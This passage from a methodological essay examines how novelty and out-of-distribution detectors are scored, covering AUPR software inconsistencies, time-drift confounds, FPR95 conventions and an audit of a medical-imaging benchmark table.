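Software can also give a useless detector a high AUPR without any luck. Suppose a detector gives every input the same score. An operator can then flag everything or nothing. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π. At zero recall, precision is 0/0, and Sameni shows that the true curve can start anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the prevalence and the tails of the score distributions. Some programs always start it at 1. If they then draw a straight line from there down to π, the area under the line is

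(1 + π) / 2.

At a prevalence of 1%, the constant score gets an AUPR of 0.505. Its average precision is 0.01.

The error also affects detectors that output only yes or no. At a prevalence of 1% and an FPR of 1%, the invented detector catches half of the unknowns with a precision of 0.34. If it reported only these alarms, its straight-line AUPR would be 0.42, compared with an average precision of 0.17. With all of its scores, its AUPR is about 0.40, so discarding almost all of the information would appear to improve the detector slightly.

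In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested ten programs that they estimate researchers have used in more than 3,000 published studies. In one test, a classifier labelled one cluster of blood cells as a certain type of immune cell and all other cells as not that type. The ten programs gave six different values for its AUPR, from 0.416 to 0.684.

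The programs differ in how they join neighbouring points and how they treat ties:

| Method | Programs | Treatment of tied scores |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | MLeval, yardstick and scikit-learn (one option in each of the last two) | a straight line across the tie, which can be much too high |
| Input order | PerfMeas | ranks tied inputs in the order they appear in the file |
| Expected curve | PRROC, precrec, TensorFlow | averages over all orders of the tied inputs |
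| Average precision | Weka, TorchEval, scikit-learn and yardstick (the other option) | one step for the whole tie |

ROCR, the tenth program, averages over the orders of tied inputs but joins the other points with straight lines and always starts its curve at a precision of 1. Breaking ties by file order can be worse than using straight lines, because a constant score produces a perfect ranking if the file lists all the unknowns first.

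These differences can reverse a competition's results. Chen and colleagues rescored 13 teams that had predicted a complication of pregnancy, using every method in the ten programs. One team came first under three methods and last under seven. In another contest, teams predicted which genes control which others, and only 1.4% of the candidate pairs were real. One of the 29 entries ranked second with PerfMeas and 25th with MLeval. Chen and colleagues gave a score of 0 to every pair that an entry left out, which would have created large groups of tied scores.

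The choice of interpolation matters much less for detectors with few tied scores. Saito and Rehmsmeier found only small differences between straight-line and correctly interpolated areas on randomly generated data, but they warn that heavy imbalance or many tied scores can leave wide gaps between points on the curve.

A developer can check a program that computes AUPR by giving every example the same score. The AUPR should equal the prevalence, π, and should not change when the file is reordered. A permutation test also gives some protection when the program joins points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, because the lines inflate the shuffled results too. With straight lines, a constant score has an AUPR of (1 + π) / 2 after every shuffle, so its p-value is 1.

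### When the labels follow the clock

*OOD-RL-Bench* documents a problem that permuting the labels would not have revealed. In the benchmark, a trained program lands a simulated spacecraft on the moon. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and at step 166 the benchmark introduces one of nine faults, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine. Eight detectors score every step for novelty, and every step from 166 onward counts as unknown.

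The benchmark's developers then scored the detectors on runs with no fault, using the same labels. The AUROC should have been 0.5, the chance level, but it was 0.675 for *pedm*, which predicts the spacecraft's next state and measures the error. It was 0.812 for *Lyapunov divergence*, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, and 0.376 for a detector based on the density of past states. The scores drift up or down over a normal run, so a detector can appear to find faults just by separating late steps from early ones.

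These results would have been significant in a permutation test, and in a sense correctly, because the scores really are related to the labels. But the relation comes from time rather than from any fault, and only the clean runs show this.

To remove the effect of time, the developers compared each step after a fault with the same step of a clean run from the same random seed. This matched-time scoring uses equal numbers of faulty and clean steps, so random guessing scores 0.5 on both AUROC and AUPR. The table shows average AUROCs over the nine faults.

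| Detector | Early steps against late steps | Matched-time |
|---|---|---|
| pedm | 0.935 | 0.874 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.539 |

Lyapunov divergence fell almost to chance. So did *cusum*, which adds up deviations from a reference value and had a matched-time AUROC of 0.495. But a detector with an average near 0.5 can still work on some faults. On its best fault, *cusum* had an FPR95 of 0.127, whereas an uninformative detector would have about 0.95. Its average therefore seems to combine some good results with others at or below chance.

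The developers also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the clean-run AUROC from the ordinary one and adds 0.5. Applied to the averages, it gives 0.59 for Lyapunov divergence and 0.76 for *pedm*. The second value is well below the matched-time result because AUROC can't exceed 1, so a perfect detector with *pedm*'s drift would get only 0.825 (1 − 0.675 + 0.5). The developers use this correction as a diagnostic and rank detectors by matched-time scores.

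Consecutive steps also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent steps would. With 334 late and 166 early steps, the formula for random rankings gives a standard error of 0.027 for one full-length run. The AUROCs of the clean runs had standard deviations between 0.117 and 0.257, about four to nine times as large. The developers therefore bootstrap whole runs instead of steps. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for *cusum* on clean data extends from 0.528 to 0.738. These results come from one simulated environment and one landing program, so the amount of drift may be very different elsewhere.

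### A significant result can still be useless

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.52 on 100,000 independent inputs, 5,000 of them unknown. The standard error for a random ranking is 0.0042, so the detector is almost five standard errors above chance, which is very unlikely to happen by luck.

But the detector would hardly help anyone. If the scores for knowns and unknowns follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% FPR raises about 1,010 alarms, of which 60 are correct. Picking 1,010 inputs at random would find about 50 unknowns. Reviewers would spend a day checking false alarms to find ten more unknowns than random picking would, and the detector would miss 4,940 unknowns.

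The opposite mistake is to dismiss a detector because a small test found nothing significant. With 10 unknowns and 990 known inputs, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 would fall short of the one-in-twenty threshold about half the time. The number of unknowns needed to detect a weak detector grows quickly as its AUROC approaches 0.5. For an 80% chance of passing the threshold, when known inputs are plentiful, a normal approximation gives:

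| True AUROC | Unknowns needed |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | about 23 |
| 0.55 | about 210 |
| 0.52 | about 1,300 |

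## What to report and how to read a published result

A significance test can show that a detector beats chance, but an operator also needs to know how it performs at a threshold they could use. The most direct measure is the TPR at a stated low FPR, for example the share of unknowns the detector catches when it flags 0.1% of known inputs.

### TPR at a low FPR

The right FPR depends on how many false alarms people can handle. A team that receives 10,000 inputs a day, nearly all of them known, and can dismiss 50 false alarms a day needs an FPR of about 0.5%.

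Researchers who study privacy attacks adopted this measure after finding AUROC unsuitable. Some of these attacks try to work out whose records a model was trained on. Suppose one attack identifies 1 in 1,000 of those people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while a second does very slightly better than chance on everyone. Both can have an AUROC of 0.5005, even though the first is a serious breach of privacy and the second is harmless. At an FPR of 0.001%, the first exposes about 101 of every 100,000 people in the training data, and the second exposes about one.

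Detectors A and B from earlier differ in the same way. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but A ranks half of the unknowns at the very top, while B spreads the unknowns out.

| | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.525 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Detector B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Random guessing | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

On an ordinary ROC plot, all three columns fall in the leftmost 5% of the width. Logarithmic axes give each tenfold change in FPR the same width, so the step from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as the step from 10% to 100%. On these axes, A starts as a nearly flat line at a TPR of 0.5, and B runs parallel to the random-guessing diagonal, with twice its TPR.

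A low FPR is hard to measure, though. With 1,000 known inputs, an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm. The relative error of a count is roughly one over its square root, so measuring that FPR to within about 10% requires 100 false alarms, or 100,000 known inputs.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a chosen limit. It is a compromise between measuring performance at one threshold and measuring it across all thresholds. With a limit of 5%, the area is 0.0256 for A, 0.0025 for B and 0.00125 for random guessing.

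Researchers often rescale these numbers because they are awkward to read. Dividing by the limit gives the average TPR over the range, which is 0.51 for A and 0.05 for B. Another method maps random guessing to 0.5 and a perfect detector to 1, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.51 for B. A's partial AUROC could be reported as 0.0256, 0.51 or 0.75, so a reader needs to know both the limit and the scaling.

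Partial AUROC leaves out thresholds nobody would use, and it doesn't depend on prevalence. But it averages over a range, so a detector that is better at an FPR of 0.5% can score higher even if it is worse at the 5% where the operator will run it. When the operating point is known, the TPR at that point is easier to interpret.

### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 also describes a single operating point, but as noted at the start, researchers disagree about which class is positive. With unknowns as positive, it measures false alarms, and with known inputs as positive, it measures missed unknowns. For A and B, changing the convention swaps the two scores exactly:

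| | Known inputs flagged at 95% of unknowns caught | Unknowns missed at 95% of known inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| Detector B | 0.475 | 0.90 |

Lower is better in both columns, so B wins under the first convention and A under the second.

In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found both conventions in well-known papers, and some papers that never state which they use. Two recent works on detecting unknowns in networks still use opposite definitions of FPR95. Wang and colleagues count known inputs wrongly flagged, while *Text Meets Topology* (2025) counts unknowns wrongly accepted. A review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), uses the same definition as Wang and colleagues.

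Even a written definition can be wrong. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, treats unknowns as positive and defines FPR95 as the FPR when 95% of known inputs are correctly classified. By that definition, FPR95 would be 5% for every detector. But the reported values vary, and on the brain-scan benchmark they are all multiples of 1/181, where 181 is the number of known test scans. The reported values must therefore be the share of known scans flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of unknowns.

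The second convention is more practical when unknowns are rare, because a developer can set its threshold using known inputs alone. Its value equals 1 minus the TPR at 5% FPR, and reporting that TPR instead avoids the ambiguity.

### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Another objection to AUROC and AUPR, from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, is that both ignore how far apart the scores are. They simulated nine detectors in three groups of three, with the same AUROC within each group. All three detectors in the first group separated known from unknown inputs perfectly. In one of them, the known and unknown scores almost touched, so a slightly misplaced threshold would ruin its performance. Another detector left a wide gap between the scores, and any threshold in that gap would work.

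Their alternative, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), needs novelty scores between 0 and 1. It plots the FPR and the false negative rate (the share of unknowns missed) against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the false negative curve) / 2.

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every known input a score of 0 and every unknown input a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a random detector has an AUTC of 0.5.

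The formula has a simpler form. A known input with a score of 0.3 is a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the area before averaging. The area under the FPR curve is therefore the mean score of the known inputs. By the same reasoning, the other area is 1 minus the mean score of the unknowns, so

AUTC = 1/2 − (mean unknown score − mean known score) / 2.

AUTC thus depends only on the gap between two averages, which can be misleading. Suppose one detector gives every known input 0.4 and every unknown 0.6. It separates them perfectly, and its AUTC is 0.40. Another gives 0 to every known input and half of the unknowns, and 1 to the other unknowns. It can't distinguish half of the unknowns from known inputs, yet its AUTC is 0.25, which looks better.

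AUTC also changes when a developer rescales the scores. If the first detector's 0.4 becomes 0.1 and its 0.6 becomes 0.9, its AUTC falls from 0.40 to 0.10, even though it raises exactly the same alarms once the developer moves the threshold to match. Many detectors output distances with no upper limit, so their AUTC depends on how someone chose to map those distances to the range from 0 to 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and also note that AUTC penalises well-calibrated probabilities and gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

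The comparison covers two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. ODIN adjusts the input image and the softmax before taking the maximum probability, and SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. All figures are percentages.

| Unknown images | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | Missed at 5% FPR, ODIN | Missed at 5% FPR, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
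| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 97.4 | 33.6 | 26.4 | 4.3 | 14.1 |
| LSUN | 97.9 | 99.1 | 35.2 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 5.0 |
| SVHN | 89.9 | 99.1 | 40.4 | 18.3 | 50.9 | 5.0 |

On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC but misses three times as many unknowns at the same FPR. AUROC ranks the detectors in the same order as their miss rates at that FPR on all three sets.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues support AUTC with an experiment in which they changed the threshold and each detector's miss rate moved most on the set where its AUTC was worst. But each detector's AUROC was also worst on that set, so the experiment doesn't show that AUTC adds anything. They leave open whether a wide gap between known and unknown scores makes a detector more robust in use. A wide gap might help if a change of camera shifted all the scores, but a developer who sets the threshold at a percentile of the known scores gets the same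 alarms however wide the gap looks.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold from known inputs or from separate validation unknowns, and keeping it for every test. This advice is more useful than their metric. Testers often choose a new threshold for each set of unknowns, which no operator could do. ODIN had an FPR and a miss rate of 18.5% each with a threshold tailored to SVHN, but it missed 50.9% of SVHN with one threshold fixed at 5% FPR for all three sets.

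### What recent benchmarks report

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on microscope images, surgical video and brain scans, with AUROC as the main metric. They also report AUPR-In and AUPR-Out for each data set. Their main table combines the two in a harmonic mean so that a high score on one doesn't make up for a low score on the other.

They do this because their test sets have the opposite imbalance to a hospital's. They acknowledge that most inputs in a clinic are known, but their average unknown set is 24 times as large as the known set for microscope images and 59 times as large for surgical video. This makes AUPR-Out almost useless on some sets. On frames from *Cholec80*, a collection of gallbladder operations, all 24 detectors have an AUPR-Out above 99%, even though one of them, RankFeat, has an AUROC of 42%, which is worse than guessing.

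The harmonic mean of AUPR-In and AUPR-Out exposes such cases, but its random baseline depends on π, the share of unknowns in the test set. Random guessing scores about π on AUPR-Out and 1 − π on AUPR-In, so their harmonic mean is 2π(1 − π). That is 0.50 on a balanced test set and about 0.03 when unknowns outnumber known inputs by 59 to 1. Averaging the harmonic mean over data sets, as the main table does, therefore mixes scores with very different baselines. Re-weighting AUPR-Out to a realistic prevalence would better reflect performance in a clinic.

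The same table lists F1 scores of 81.88, 80.08 and 73.65, which readers could easily mistake for detection scores. They measure how well the underlying classifiers sort known images into their classes. Gutbrod and colleagues use F1 here instead of accuracy because the classes are unbalanced.

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) reports the TPR at 5% FPR, AUROC, AUPR, F1 and accuracy. It treats unknowns as positive and includes AUPR because that metric is informative when unknowns are rare. It defines F1 without giving a threshold, so the F1 column is hard to interpret.

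Their main proposal is a form of cross-validation in which every part contains all the known classes, but each unknown class is kept whole within one part. A detector that trains on sample unknowns is then tested only on unknown classes that were not in its training data.

To check the method, they compared eight detectors over 100 random splits as a reference, then counted how many of ten cross-validation runs reproduced the significant differences between pairs of detectors. At a significance level of 0.1, the average was 9.9 runs out of 10 for the TPR at 5% FPR and between 8.6 and 9.0 for the other metrics. AUPR produced the fewest differences that were absent from the reference, at 0.5 runs out of 10 against 1.0 for the TPR. A single-threshold metric can therefore be stable enough to compare detectors, at least with plenty of data. Most of the known inputs here came from two CIFAR sets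 of 60,000 images each.

An FPR of 5% is still high when unknowns are rare. With CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown, the best detector that used no sample unknowns caught 77% of the unknowns at that FPR. At a prevalence of 1%, it would raise 77 correct alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 inputs. Another detector, KLM, caught 4.7%, slightly less than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

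Training data can matter more than the choice of detector. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and handwritten digits as the unknowns, the EBO detector caught 16% of unknowns at 5% FPR. It caught 97% after the network had trained on images of other digits. The second result applies to an operator who already knows roughly what kind of unknown to expect.

### Auditing one table

The brain-scan results in *OpenMIBOOD* include enough detail for a full check. The known inputs are 181 head MRI scans. In one test, the unknowns are abdominal MRI scans from the CHAOS collection, which has 20 scans, 90% of them used for testing. The test therefore has 18 unknowns among 199 inputs, a prevalence of 9.0%.

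Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, an AUPR-In of about 0.91 and an AUPR-Out of about 0.09, or slightly more on such a small set. Hermary and colleagues consider this simple baseline an advantage of AUPR, because anyone who knows the share of unknowns can see how far a score is above chance. If a paper gives no counts, readers can roughly estimate the prevalence from the AUPR of a detector whose AUROC is near 0.5.

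The table shows four of the 24 detectors. MSP is the maximum softmax probability. ASH removes the weakest signals inside the network before scoring an input, while NNGuide and Relation compare the input with training examples. The lift and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures for 10,000 scans, assuming 1% are unknown.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPR-Out | Lift | FPR95 | False alarms per 10,000 | Precision |
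|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.797 | 0.195 | 2.2 | 43.6% | 4,321 | 0.02 |
| ASH | 0.961 | 0.504 | 5.6 | 3.9% | 383 | 0.21 |
| NNGuide | 0.954 | 0.798 | 8.8 | 27.6% | 2,735 | 0.04 |
| Relation | 0.993 | 0.961 | 10.6 | 11.6% | 1,149 | 0.08 |

With only 18 unknowns, catching 95% means catching all of them, so FPR95 depends entirely on the lowest-ranked abdominal scan.

If no scores are tied, the published figures for ASH imply that it ranks seven head scans first, then all 18 abdominal scans (the unknowns), then the other 174 head scans. There are 18 × 181 = 3,258 pairs of an unknown and a known scan, and an AUROC of 96.13% means that 126 of them are in the wrong order. The FPR95 of 3.87% is 7/181, so seven head scans rank above the lowest abdominal scan. Since 126 is 18 × 7, each of those seven must rank above all 18 abdominal scans.

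This order also shows how the software computed the AUPR. Average precision would be 0.524, while joining the points with straight lines gives the published value of 0.504.

At the threshold that catches all 18 abdominal scans, 18 of ASH's 25 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.72. If 1% of 10,000 scans were unknowns, the same threshold would catch all 100 but raise 383 false alarms, so precision would fall to 0.21. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would be 0.025. The seven false alarms are head scans that rank above every abdominal scan, so a stricter threshold would lower precision by missing abdominal scans before it removed any false alarms.

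By the same method, Relation ranks 16 of the 18 abdominal scans above every head scan, the 17th below three head scans and the last below 21. Catching 17 would need an FPR of 1.7%, compared with 11.6% for all 18. That one scan makes Relation's FPR95 three times as high as ASH's, although Relation is clearly better at every stricter threshold.

Luck can't explain ASH's AUROC of 0.961, which is more than six standard errors above 0.5 (the standard error for random rankings of this test set is 0.072). The number of false alarms is much less certain. For 7 false alarms out of 181, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion, runs from 1.9% to 7.8%, or from about 190 to 770 false alarms per 10,000 scans. For 18 catches out of 18, it runs from 82% to 100%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the threshold was chosen using the test labels and the head scans come from a study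 that scanned some people repeatedly.

A detector with a perfect test result could still raise many false alarms. Nine of the 24 detectors have an AUROC of 100% on the abdominal scans, but zero false alarms among 181 head scans is still compatible with an FPR of about 2%, or about 200 false alarms per 10,000 scans.

ASH separates abdominal scans from head scans far better than chance, but at a prevalence of 1%, about four in five of its alarms would be false. The Relation method would be a better choice for an operator who can accept missing an occasional abdominal scan. Neither result applies to harder unknowns. On head scans with stroke damage, ASH has an AUROC of 0.576, and it would have to flag 92% of the ordinary scans to catch 95% of the damaged ones.

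### What a report should include

This audit was possible only because the counts were published and the test set was tiny. A file of scores and true labels would have made the reconstruction unnecessary. *OOD-RL-Bench* is a good example for baselines, since it explains that guessing scores about 0.5 on its matched-time AUPR but would score 0.668 on the unmatched version. To let a reader repeat the audit, a report needs:

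- the number of known and unknown test inputs for each kind of unknown, and how many separate patients, videos or runs they come from;
- the positive class for every metric, including FPR95;
- the four cells of the confusion table at one threshold, with the rule and the data that set the threshold;
- the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, or preferably the scores and labels themselves;
- the random baseline beside each AUPR and F1, the software that computed the AUPR, and the kind of averaging behind the F1;
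- the prevalence expected in use, with the precision and the number of alarms it implies;
- any unknowns used for training or tuning, and the number of methods and settings tried;
- a confidence interval for each main result, calculated by resampling whole patients, videos or runs.
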